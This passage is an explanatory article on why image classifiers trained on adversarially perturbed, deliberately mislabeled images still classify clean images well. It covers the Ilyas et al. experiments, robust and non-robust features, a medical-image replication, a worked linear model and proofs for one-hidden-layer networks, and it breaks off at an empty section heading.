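# Why training on mislabeled adversarial perturbations generalizes: the theoretical accounts

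## What was the experiment, and what did it find?

Perturbation learning means training a neural network on images that have been altered slightly to fool a different network, with each image labeled as the class the alteration was meant to make that other network predict. Almost every label looks wrong to a person, with frogs labeled "horse" and horses labeled "cat". Yet a network trained only on these images classifies ordinary, correctly labeled images far better than chance. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues reported this result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) and argued that the alterations, which look like faint noise, contain patterns that really do predict the class. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki later gave mathematical accounts of the effect. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) proves a version of it for a network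 with one hidden layer, and *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) covers wide networks and uses the name "perturbation learning" for the procedure.

### Classifiers and the perturbations that fool them

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and color channel, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of color photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three color channels, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions with different predictions, and the surface between those regions is its decision boundary.

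Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. It adjusts the network's weights by following a gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input picture, with the weights held fixed. It then has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Someone with access to the network can use this gradient to find small changes to a picture that alter the prediction. Such a change is an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is an adversarial example. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the new class in advance, say "cat", and changes the picture to lower the loss for "cat".

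Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the measure, and three are common. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L0 norm is the number of values that change. The same perturbation can be small by one measure and large by another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.009 gives an L2 norm of about 0.5, and so does shifting one value by 0.5. The first change is about two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, which nobody would notice, while the second makes one dot a visibly different color. Networks are vulnerable under several of these measures. For instance, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of what such perturbations reveal about deep learning, illustrates perturbations limited in three different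 norms, each of which fools a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a relatively large fraction of adversarial examples also fool networks trained from scratch on a disjoint set of images. This suggests that the perturbations exploit more than the quirks of the network they came from, because otherwise a network trained on different data would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

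### The procedure

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the perturbations carry information about classes by making them the only thing that reliably predicted the labels. Their procedure had five steps.

1. Train a first network f on ordinary images with correct labels.
2. For each training image x with true class y, choose a target label t.
3. Find an image x′ near x that f classifies as t, by minimizing f's loss for t over all images within a perturbation budget ε of the original:

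   x′ = argmin L(z, t) over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

4. Put the pair (x′, t) into a new training set and leave out the original pair (x, y).
5. Train a second network g from scratch on the new set alone, then measure its accuracy on the original test images with their true labels.

For step 3 they used projected gradient descent. Each round moves the picture a fixed distance against the gradient of the loss for t, then brings it back to the nearest allowed point if it has gone beyond the budget. They ran 100 rounds with steps of length 0.1. The budget, measured in the L2 norm, was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with photographs sorted into nine broad groups such as dog, bird and insect. Five steps in a straight line would use up the CIFAR-10 budget, so the attack had many rounds left to search for the most effective perturbation of the allowed size.

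The choice of target in step 2 affects what the second network can learn. Kumano and colleagues explain this with an example of three classes, frog, horse and cat. Under deterministic relabeling, a fixed rule sets the target, so frogs become "horse", horses become "cat" and cats become "frog". Every frog picture then has a perturbation towards "horse" and the label "horse". The second network can fit the training labels by relying on the perturbation, so that the faint horse pattern means "horse", or by relying on what a person sees, so that a frog shape means "horse" and a horse shape means "cat". On a clean test picture of a frog, the rule based on shape gives the wrong answer, "horse", but the rule based on perturbations gives "frog" if natural frog pictures contain the same kind of faint pattern that the attack adds to push a picture towards "frog".

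Random relabeling removes that conflict. Ilyas and colleagues drew the target uniformly from all classes, including the true one, so frog pictures carried each label equally often and only the perturbation predicted the label. Deterministic relabeling is therefore the harder test. A network that learns only from visible shapes should score about 10% on ten classes after random relabeling, the same as guessing, but close to zero after deterministic relabeling, because it would have learned to match each shape with a wrong label.

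Two better-known kinds of training are easy to confuse with this one. Adversarial training also uses perturbed images, but it keeps the true labels, generates fresh perturbations throughout training, and aims at a network that resists attack. Perturbation learning has no such aim, and the second network is typically as easy to fool as the first. Research on noisy labels, for its part, starts from a data set in which some fraction of the labels, perhaps 20%, is wrong, and asks how a network can learn from the correct majority. Kumano and colleagues stress that in their setting all the labels are wrong, so there is no correct majority to learn from. (The random draw by Ilyas and colleagues leaves about one label in ten correct on CIFAR-10, with the other nine classes equally common among the rest. That is no majority either.)

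### Accuracy on clean images

Ilyas and colleagues reported these accuracies on the unaltered test sets:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random relabeling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, deterministic relabeling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% is more impressive than it looks, because the right comparison is with a score near zero. Ilyas and colleagues also scored the same network against the shifted labels, counting each test image as correct if the network gave the class that the relabeling rule assigns. It scored 16.2%, whereas it would have scored about 6% if its errors had fallen evenly over the nine wrong classes. So visible shapes misled the network some of the time, but it followed the pattern in the perturbations more often.

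The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 figures because the dataset's groups are very unequal in size. According to the paper's appendix, "dog" covers 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes involved. If the test images keep those proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, not far below 64.4%. The second network seems unlikely to have learned that strategy, because random relabeling makes all nine labels equally common, and the fixed rule gives the label "dog" to the images of a much smaller group.

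In a control experiment on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained first network, whose predictions mostly don't change under perturbations of this size. With random relabeling, the second network's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 25.2%. With deterministic relabeling, it fell to 5.8%, while accuracy measured against the shifted labels rose to 65.5%, because the second network had learned those labels and classified frogs, for example, as horses. The relabeling procedure alone therefore doesn't teach a network the right classes, and most of the effect depends on perturbations that exploit the weaknesses of an ordinary network. But 25.2% is well above guessing, which suggests that perturbations computed from a robust network can also teach a second network something.

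The second networks scored 55% after random relabeling and 44% after deterministic relabeling on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with somewhat different images, so overfitting to the much-used original test set is unlikely to explain their accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues reported accuracy at the last training iteration rather than the best one, because held-out images from the relabeled set are mislabeled in the same way, and accuracy on them doesn't show how well a network will do on clean images.

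The experiment also bears on why one perturbation fools many networks. Ilyas and colleagues computed perturbations from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and trained five different architectures on the resulting images with deterministic labels. The architectures that learned best from the perturbations were also, after ordinary training, the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is consistent with the idea that networks share adversarial examples because they learn similar patterns from the data, although five architectures make a small sample.

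Kumano and colleagues later replicated the basic effect on CIFAR-10 and on two sets of small grayscale images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### Robust and non-robust features

To describe what the second network had learned, Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature for problems with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function h that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. The number could measure how furry an image is, or something no person has a word for.

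A feature is *useful* (ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0) if it correlates with the label:

E[y · h(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over the data distribution. A useful feature is *robustly useful* (γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0) if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ(x):

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · h(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A *useful, non-robust feature* satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the label. If the worst allowed perturbation lowers y · h(x) by 0.2 on every input, the correlation falls to 0.1 and the feature is robust. If the perturbation lowers it by 0.5, the correlation becomes −0.2 and the feature is non-robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the budget and the norm as well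 as on the feature, and a feature that is robust at a small budget may not be robust at a larger one.

Ilyas and colleagues used these definitions to state their goals for the two relabeled data sets. In both, non-robust features should correlate positively with the new label. Robust features should be almost uncorrelated with it after random relabeling and negatively correlated with it after deterministic relabeling. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that the attack only approximates these conditions, because nobody can list all the features of an image and adjust them one by one.

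They reason that, because the perturbation is small, the robust features of x′ still indicate the original class, which is why people still see a frog. But the first network classifies x′ as a horse, so some non-robust features must now indicate "horse". The second network learns from those features and classifies clean images correctly, so the features must also be present and predictive in clean images. On this view, the first network is vulnerable because it relies on real but fragile regularities in the data.

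The second step needs evidence, because a perturbation could change a network's prediction without containing anything predictive. Ilyas and colleagues conceded in a footnote that such perturbations exist. The computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which a second network cannot learn to generalize. The second network's measured accuracy supports the step, but only for the kind of perturbation used in the experiment. Ilyas and colleagues therefore claim that non-robust features do cause vulnerability, and they leave open the possibility that other things cause it too.

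The experiment bears on two hypotheses but does not support them equally. The *feature hypothesis* holds that adversarial perturbations contain information about classes that a network can learn from. The deterministic result comes close to demonstrating this for the networks tested, since the visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong classes throughout. The stronger *non-robust-feature hypothesis* adds that this information consists of predictive but non-robust features, and that networks are vulnerable because they rely on them.

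One can accept that adversarial perturbations contain class features without accepting that those features are non-robust. Kumano and colleagues defend the first claim and explicitly leave the second open. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also accepts the first claim, but proposes that people can identify some of the features, and that this partly explains why a network trained on the mislabeled images generalizes. This proposal is in tension with Ilyas and colleagues' description of non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, although their formal definition doesn't mention human comprehension.

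Ilyas and colleagues tested the stronger hypothesis with a further experiment. They built a second kind of CIFAR-10 training set, this time with correct labels, that was meant to contain only robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on clean test images and 48.2% under attack at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with about 95% and 4.5% for a network trained the same way on the original images. Changing only the data had removed a good part of the vulnerability, which is evidence about its cause that perturbation learning alone does not provide.

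Several research groups published critical comments on the paper in the online journal *Distill* in 2019. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even the initially skeptical commenters replicated and extended the experimental finding.

### A test on biomedical images

Most of this evidence comes from photographs of animals and everyday objects. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the random-relabeling experiment on five data sets from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardized medical images from sources including CT, radiography, ultrasound and tissue slides. They trained a convolutional network (a WideResNet) on each set, perturbed each training image it classified correctly towards a randomly chosen class, and trained a new network of the same design on the results. No network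 started from pretrained weights, which could have brought in features from elsewhere. They computed the perturbations with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and limited each one to an L∞ norm of 4/255. For a color image of the size they used, 32 by 32 pixels, this permits an L2 norm of up to about 0.87, somewhat more than the 0.5 of the CIFAR-10 experiment.

Mouton and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, because some medical classes are much rarer than others. The second networks beat chance on all five datasets. They scored 59.2% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where guessing would give 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, they scored 81.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

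Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially to discourage them from using non-robust features. Balanced accuracy dropped from 88.6% to 76.1% on PathMNIST, and from 82.9% to 72.6% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. However, the adversarially trained networks kept an accuracy between 57% and 74% under a strong attack that reduced normally trained networks to almost zero. Mouton and colleagues conclude that non-robust features contribute to ordinary accuracy. But adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses, so the loss of non-robust features may not explain the whole drop.

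The results were more surprising when they corrupted the test images with blur, noise, contrast changes and the like, because the definition of a non-robust feature doesn't imply that it is fragile under changes no attacker designed. The ordinary networks' accuracy fell to 24.9% on PathMNIST and 27.7% on OctMNIST, while the adversarially trained ones still reached 45.8% and 60.9%. The networks that had learned only from perturbations mostly dropped to just above chance. PneumoniaMNIST was the exception, where such a network still did well on corrupted images and adversarial training brought no advantage.

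Mouton and colleagues' scores are good evidence that perturbations of medical images contain class information, but weaker evidence that all of it is non-robust. They reason that a second network that beats chance must be using only non-robust features, because random relabeling leaves the visible features uncorrelated with the labels. With two classes, that holds only if the draw can return the true class, which leaves about half the images correctly labeled. They did not run the harder deterministic test or repeat the procedure with a robust first network, the control that still gave 25.2% on CIFAR-10. The study also covers only classification, with one type of network and small two-dimensional images.

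## Why can a wrongly labeled image teach the right class?

Perturbation learning also works for a linear classifier on artificial data, so it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to deep networks. In this simpler setting, each step takes only a line or two of algebra. The example below is a new calculation, not a published result, but its components are standard. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used the same kind of data and the same training rule to study how many examples a robust classifier needs.

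### A linear model

Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

x = yμ + z

The vector μ is fixed, and z is Gaussian noise with d independent entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The two classes therefore form round clouds of points centered on μ and −μ. A linear classifier has a weight vector w and uses the sign of w · x, the sum of the products of matching entries of w and x, as its prediction.

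The first classifier's weights are the average of the N training inputs, with the inputs of class −1 multiplied by −1:

w = average of y_n x_n

Ilyas and colleagues give −y(w · x) as the simplest example of a classification loss. Its gradient doesn't depend on w, so gradient descent from zero moves w in a straight line along the average of y_n x_n. Training keeps making w longer, but its length doesn't affect the predictions.

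Now choose a target label t_n, again +1 or −1, for each training input. The score w · x rises fastest in the direction of w itself, so the most effective perturbation with an L2 norm of ε is

ε t_n w/‖w‖

The second classifier, v, comes from the same averaging rule, applied to the perturbed inputs and their target labels:

v = average of t_n (x_n + ε t_n w/‖w‖) = (average of t_n x_n) + ε w/‖w‖

The target label t_n appears twice in the perturbation term, once as the direction of the attack and once as the training label, and it cancels because t_n × t_n = 1 for either value. For an input of class −1 with target +1, the attack adds a small multiple of w, and the averaging rule counts the input with a plus sign. For an input of class +1 with target −1, the attack subtracts the same multiple, and the rule counts the input with a minus sign. Both perturbations therefore push v in the direction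 of w. All N perturbations contribute the same vector, so averaging doesn't shrink them.

A label that is wrong for an image can still be right for the perturbation in it. Kumano and colleagues proved that the same cancellation occurs in a network with one hidden layer, and they later proved a theorem that extends the idea to very wide networks.

The information in the perturbation comes from the correctly labeled data. Since w is the average of all the original training inputs with their true labels, each perturbed input contains a small copy of everything the first classifier learned, including its mistakes. The cancellation makes the two classifiers agree, but the second is accurate only because the first was. If the first had learned from meaningless labels, the second would have picked up the same useless direction just as readily.

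### Random target labels

The other part of v is the average of t_n x_n. With random relabeling, its terms have random signs, so it shrinks towards zero as N grows, while the perturbation term keeps its length ε. How large ε has to be therefore depends on the amount of data.

Take d = 1,000, N = 10,000 and ‖μ‖ = 3. For a new clean input, y(v · x) is a Gaussian quantity with mean v · μ and standard deviation ‖v‖, and the prediction is correct when this quantity is positive. Hence

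accuracy = Φ(v · μ / ‖v‖)

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below s. The best possible weights point along μ and give Φ(3), or 99.87%. This agrees with *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019), which puts the lowest possible error for this separation at around 0.1%.

The first classifier comes close to that limit. Its weights are μ plus noise averaged over 10,000 inputs, and that noise has a squared length of about d/N = 0.1. So ‖w‖² is about 9 + 0.1 = 9.1, and ‖w‖ is about 3.02. Since w · μ is about 9, the accuracy is Φ(9/3.02) = Φ(2.98), or about 99.9%.

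For the second classifier, the average of t_n x_n is almost pure noise, again with a squared length of about 0.1. In 1,000 dimensions this noise is nearly perpendicular to w, so the squared lengths add.

- At ε = 1, v · μ is about 2.98 and ‖v‖ is about √(0.1 + 1) = 1.05. The accuracy is Φ(2.84), or about 99.8%.
- At ε = 0.1, v · μ is about 0.298 and ‖v‖ is about √(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.33. The accuracy is Φ(0.90), or about 82%.

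The second figure is for a draw in which exactly half of the random targets match the true labels. In a typical draw of 10,000, the number of matches differs from half by about 50, which moves the accuracy to roughly 74% or 87%, depending on the direction. The average over many draws is about 81%. At ε = 1, the same imbalance makes almost no difference.

A perturbation of length 1 is small, about 3% of the length of a typical input, which is about 32. Spread over 1,000 entries, it changes each by about 0.03, while the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 1. The second classifier can still learn from it because averaging over the training set reduces the noise to a length of √(d/N), and accuracy depends on the size of ε relative to that. In this model, even an extremely faint perturbation is therefore enough if there is enough data. With ε = 0.1, a training set of 1,000 inputs would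 give an accuracy of only about 61%, while a million would give 99.8%.

The perturbations don't have to change the first classifier's prediction. At ε = 1, when the target is the wrong class, the attack moves only about 2% of the training inputs across the first classifier's boundary. The rest move closer to the boundary but stay on the correct side. The reasoning of Ilyas and colleagues relied on perturbed images that the first network classified as the target, but in the linear model with random relabeling, a slight shift towards the target is enough.

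### Opposite target labels

With two classes, the deterministic version of the experiment gives every input the opposite label, t_n = −y_n. The average of t_n x_n is then exactly −w, and no amount of data makes it shrink:

v = −w + ε w/‖w‖ = (ε/‖w‖ − 1) w

The second classifier is now a multiple of the first, so its answers depend only on the sign of the multiplier. If ε is below ‖w‖, the multiplier is negative and the two classifiers disagree on every input. If ε is above ‖w‖, they agree on every input. With the numbers above, the second classifier's accuracy jumps from 0.1% to 99.9% as ε passes 3.02, with no gradual improvement in between.

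| Budget ε | Accuracy, random relabeling | Accuracy, opposite relabeling | Attacks towards the wrong class that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 84% |

The threshold ‖w‖ is the average distance of the training inputs from the first classifier's boundary, counting inputs on the wrong side as negative. Each input's distance is y_n(w · x_n)/‖w‖, and the average of y_n x_n is w, so the average distance is (w · w)/‖w‖ = ‖w‖. Opposite relabeling therefore starts to work when the budget exceeds this average distance.

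That is also the budget at which the feature w · x becomes non-robust on the training data. Measured as a distance from the boundary, the feature is h(x) = w · x/‖w‖. (Rescaling it to unit variance would not change any signs.) Its average correlation with the true label is ‖w‖, and the worst perturbation of length ε lowers y · h(x) by exactly ε on every input, leaving a correlation of ‖w‖ − ε. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls this the feature's robust usefulness, and here it turns negative exactly where the second classifier recovers. On new inputs it turns negative slightly earlier, at about 2.98 instead of 3.02, because w has fitted some of the noise in its training set.

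Half of this link also holds for nonlinear features. Suppose h is any γ-robustly useful feature. The perturbed input x′ is within the budget, so the average of y · h(x′) is at least γ. With two classes and opposite labels t = −y, the average of t · h(x′) is then at most −γ, so a classifier that relies on h alone learns it with the wrong sign. In this setting, the negative correlation that Ilyas and colleagues aimed for follows directly from the definition of robust usefulness.

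High accuracy after random relabeling is evidence that the perturbations contain class information, but it doesn't show that the information is non-robust. In the linear model at ε = 1, the second classifier learns the feature w · x almost perfectly, even though this feature is robust, with about two thirds of its correlation with the true label remaining under the worst attack. For image experiments, Goh (2019) estimates in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features can account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy after random relabeling.

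### Adding a visible feature

In the deterministic image experiment, a perturbed frog still looks like a frog despite its new label. The model so far leaves out this important part of the experiment because it has only one feature. Once ε exceeds ‖w‖, the average perturbed input lies on the target's side of the boundary, so the opposite labels are mostly right according to that feature.

Ilyas and colleagues analyzed a Gaussian model in which the noise can be larger in some directions than in others. The best classifier accounts for both the noise in each feature and the distance between the classes. If the noise is independent across features, each feature's weight is proportional to its class mean divided by its noise variance. They trace adversarial vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The effect of a change on the classifier depends on the change's size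 relative to the noise in the data, while the limit on the attacker applies to its Euclidean length.

Suppose a visible feature has class means of +3 and −3 and a noise standard deviation of 1, while a faint feature has class means of +0.1 and −0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.02. The faint feature is more reliable because its means are five standard deviations from zero, while the visible feature's are three. But a shift of 0.2 is enough to move the faint feature from one class mean to the other. The best weight for each feature is its mean divided by its variance, which gives 3/1 = 3 for the visible feature and 0.1/0.0004 = 250 for the faint one.

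An attacker who can change an input by at most 0.2 will put nearly all of that change into the faint feature, because its weight is much larger. For an input of class +1, the faint feature's mean falls from 0.1 to −0.1, while the visible feature's mean stays at 3. Each input is then relabeled as the opposite class, so the visible feature is paired with the wrong class throughout the training set, but the faint feature agrees with the new labels. The best weights for the relabeled data are −3 for the visible feature and 250 for the faint one.

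On a clean input of class +1, the visible feature contributes −9 on average to this second classifier's score and the faint feature contributes 25, so the average total is 16, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 25) = 5.8. The classifier's accuracy on clean inputs is therefore Φ(2.74), or about 99.7%, even though it has learned the visible feature backwards. But with a budget of 0.05, the faint feature stays robust and the classifier learns both features backwards.

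This is much closer to the image experiment. It also shows that the result depends on how the second classifier learns. The simple averaging rule does not account for noise levels and would assign a weight of −3 to the visible feature and 0.1 to the non-robust one. The visible feature would then decide nearly every prediction, and accuracy would be about 0.1%. A non-robust feature makes success with opposite labels possible, but the learner must also give it enough weight to overcome the visible feature. For this case, Kumano and colleagues also need to assume that the first network uses only non-robust features.

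### Gaussian data with almost every label wrong

Linear classifiers on Gaussian data can also learn despite apparently wrong labels, for a different reason. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) studies adversarial training, which keeps the true labels. With a large enough perturbation budget, the attack moves nearly every input into the other class's region, so almost the whole training set looks mislabeled. The classifier can still reach the best possible accuracy on clean data.

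Hayes used an L∞ budget ε and the same linear loss as above. Let m be the class mean of a single input value, with m > 0, so that a positive weight is correct. On average, one training step of size η changes the weight as follows:

- a negative weight rises by η(ε + m);
- a positive weight falls by η(ε − m), if ε is larger than m.

The attack always pushes the weight towards zero, while the data always push it upwards, so the rises are larger than the falls and the weight spends more time above zero. In an example from Hayes, with m = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = 0.5, the weight repeats a six-step cycle and is positive in five of the steps. More generally, rises and falls must balance over a long run, so the weight is positive for a fraction ½(1 + m/ε) of the time. That fraction is 55% when ε is ten times m, and it approaches one half as ε grows.

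In perturbation learning, the perturbations supply the correct direction, and the original content of the inputs either averages out or points the wrong way. This is the reverse of Hayes's setting, where the true labels supply the correct direction and the perturbations interfere with it.

Hayes tested this in 100 dimensions, with a mean of 1 and a noise variance of 1 in each. Classifiers trained with budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4 times the mean all reached perfect test accuracy after about ten passes through the data. At ten times the mean, accuracy averaged between 80% and 90% for the linear loss and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks. With the hinge loss, it swung between 0% and 100% during training. The argument about the sign of the weights covers budgets of any size, but with a very large budget the outcome depends on when training stops.

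The pattern did not carry over to photographs. Hayes adversarially trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. When the attack could change each pixel value by about half its full range or more, test accuracy never rose above 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. Hayes concludes that researchers should be cautious about applying lessons from simple Gaussian models to real data. This result doesn't contradict the perturbation-learning results on CIFAR-10, which involve a different procedure and far smaller perturbations, but Hayes's warning applies equally to the linear calculation above.

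Schmidt and colleagues regard the simplicity of the Gaussian model as a strength. Their main result is that robust learning needs many more examples even in this easy case, and the same difficulty applies to any harder problem that contains it. That defense works for proofs that something is hard but not for proofs that something is possible, because a method that succeeds on two round clouds of points may fail on photographs. The linear model shows how wrongly labeled inputs can teach the right classes, but determining whether neural networks learn the same way requires separate proofs and experiments.

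## What is proved for small networks when training examples are nearly orthogonal?

The linear calculation works because its classifier is a signed average of the training inputs. A network with a hidden layer can have curved decision boundaries, so the same reasoning need not apply to it, but Kumano and colleagues showed that it does for one hidden layer when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. The trained network then classifies inputs the same way as a linear classifier built from a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the target labels cancel as before. With random target labels, the second network therefore agrees with the first on most inputs. Neither CIFAR-10 nor MNIST can fully meet the orthogonality condition.

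### The network and its training

The network passes an input x with d entries to m hidden units, and its output is

f(x) = Σ_j a_j φ(w_j · x)

where w_j is the weight vector of hidden unit j. The output weight a_j is 1/√m for half of the units and −1/√m for the other half. (An appendix extends the main formula to unequal halves.) The function φ is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a slope γ between 0 and 1. The sign of f(x) is the prediction, so the theorems cover only two classes.

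Training changes the hidden weights and leaves the output weights fixed. It lowers the average of either the exponential loss, exp(−y f(x)), or the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))), by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Neither loss ever reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, but their direction converges. The theorems describe the network in the limit as training time goes to infinity.

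### A nonlinear network with a linear boundary

Everything rests on a theorem that Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, proved about ordinary training, with no adversarial examples involved. Let R_min and R_max be the lengths of the shortest and longest of the N training inputs, and let p be the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between two different ones. The inputs count as nearly orthogonal if

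p ≤ γ³ R_min⁴ / (3N R_max²)

Under this condition, the trained network's decision on any input z is

sign f(z) = sign(q · z), where q = Σ_n λ_n y_n x_n

and each weight λ_n lies between 1/(2R_max²) and 3/(2γ²R_min²). The network can have any width and start from any weights.

The proof uses an earlier result about where gradient flow ends up. In the limit, the weights satisfy the first-order conditions of an optimization problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score y f(x) of at least 1. These conditions make each hidden unit's weight vector a combination of the training inputs. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal they barely interfere with one another, so every λ_n is positive. All units with a positive output weight end up with the same weights v, and all units with a negative one end up with the same weights u:

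v = (1/√m) (Σ₊ λ_n x_n − γ Σ₋ λ_n x_n)

u = (1/√m) (Σ₋ λ_n x_n − γ Σ₊ λ_n x_n)

Here Σ₊ runs over the training inputs of class +1 and Σ₋ over those of class −1. However many hidden units it has, the network now acts like one with two:

f(z) = (√m/2) (φ(v · z) − φ(u · z))

Since φ is strictly increasing, f(z) is positive exactly when v · z is larger than u · z. The difference v − u is a positive multiple of q, so the decision depends only on the sign of q · z, and the bend in φ affects only the size of the score.

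The bounds on λ_n prevent a few training inputs from dominating the sum. For inputs of equal length and γ = 0.5, no weight can be more than 12 times another. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, proved a tighter bound on this ratio, which approaches 1/γ² (4 in this example) as the inputs approach exact orthogonality. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal and equally long, all the weights are equal and q points along the average of y_n x_n, which is the linear classifier of the previous section.

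A linear boundary can fit the training data and still do no better than chance on new data. Frei and colleagues give an example with four clusters of points, centered on μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where the first two clusters form one class and the last two the other. No linear boundary separates these classes, but in enough dimensions the network still fits every training label, and it scores 50% on new inputs. The theorems on natural images compare the second network's predictions with the first network's, not with the true labels, so in this example the two networks could agree perfectly and both be right only half the time.

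### From the first network to the second

Kumano and colleagues begin with an attack on the linear boundary, which is simpler than an attack on the network itself. The most effective perturbation of length ε towards the target label t_n gives

x′_n = x_n + ε t_n q/‖q‖

The perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of the clean training inputs, each multiplied by its true label. Nearly orthogonal inputs can't cancel one another, so every training image contributes to the sum. Kumano and colleagues conclude that the perturbation contains class features. The term "feature" is loose here, because the sum also contains everything peculiar to the individual images. The sum helps with new images only to the extent that images of the same class have something in common. Any two nearly orthogonal images can have only a little in common, although small overlaps can add up over a large training set.

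If the perturbed inputs are also nearly orthogonal, the theorem applies a second time. The second network's decision is the sign of Σ λ′_n t_n (x′_n · z), with new weights λ′_n. Substituting the formula for x′_n and dividing by the sum of the weights leaves two terms:

- the image term, Σ λ′_n t_n (x_n · z) / Σ λ′_n;
- the perturbation term, ε (q · z)/‖q‖.

The target label cancels out of the perturbation term, which always has the same sign as the first network's decision. The image term is what the second network learns from the unperturbed images and their target labels. The two networks agree wherever the perturbation term is larger in magnitude than the image term.

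Near-orthogonality also limits the perturbation budget ε. The perturbations all lie along one direction, q, so they add ε² or −ε², plus cross terms, to the inner product of any two inputs. If the inputs' squared lengths are about d, the condition allows inner products of at most about γ³d/(3N), so ε can be at most a constant times √(d/N).

### Which term is larger

Kumano and colleagues compare the order of each term, meaning its growth rate without constant factors, as N and d grow. They assume that the squared length of every input, including the clean test input z, grows in proportion to d. The weights λ_n and λ′_n are then of order 1/d, and ‖q‖ is of order √(N/d). They set the budget at the largest order allowed, √(d/N).

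The sum Σ λ_n y_n (x_n · z) has both positive and negative terms, and the theorem does not limit how much they cancel. Kumano and colleagues also assume that the sum is of the same order as the sum of the absolute values of its terms. This means that z must overlap with the training images in a way that largely matches their labels. The assumption is plausible for a picture that clearly belongs to one class, but it presupposes some of the regularity that makes learning possible.

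The results for two kinds of clean input are as follows.

| Clean input z | Target labels | Image term | Perturbation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak overlap with every training input | Fixed by a rule | d/√N | d/√N |
| Weak overlap with every training input | Random | at most d/N | d/√N |
| Copy of one training input | Fixed by a rule | d/N | d/N |
| Copy of one training input | Random | at most d/N | d/N |

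With random targets, the image term mostly averages out, as in the linear model. For an input that overlaps weakly with the whole training set, the perturbation term therefore outgrows the image term by a factor of √N. For a copy of a training input, only one product matters, so the image term does not average out.

Theorem 4.2 in the paper generalizes the rows for random labels. As N and d grow, the two networks give the same answer on z with probability at least 99.99%, unless z meets both of these conditions:

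- its inner product with at least one training input is of order d, as large as for a copy;
- its inner products with all the remaining training inputs add up to no more than order d.

Examples of such exceptions are x₁ itself and x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Kumano and colleagues point out that test sets normally exclude near-copies of training images, so the exceptions should be rare in practice. In the case of x₁, the second network has learned to output t₁ for an almost identical picture, and it gives the same output for x₁ itself.

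This list of exceptions is too short. It omits, for example, an input that overlaps faintly with x₁ and not at all with any other training input. The theorem counts this input as safe because it has no strong overlap. But each term is a single product involving x₁ · z, as it is for a copy of x₁, and the sign of the image term depends on a random label. The error comes from a probability bound in the proof that is informative only when the weighted overlaps add up to well over 1. The appendix also gives a sharper bound, Hoeffding's inequality, but does not use it because it is more complicated to apply. That inequality gives the missing requirement that the overlaps be spread over a growing number of training inputs. Typical test images probably meet this requirement, so the gap affects the statement of the theorem more than its main message.

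### Opposite target labels

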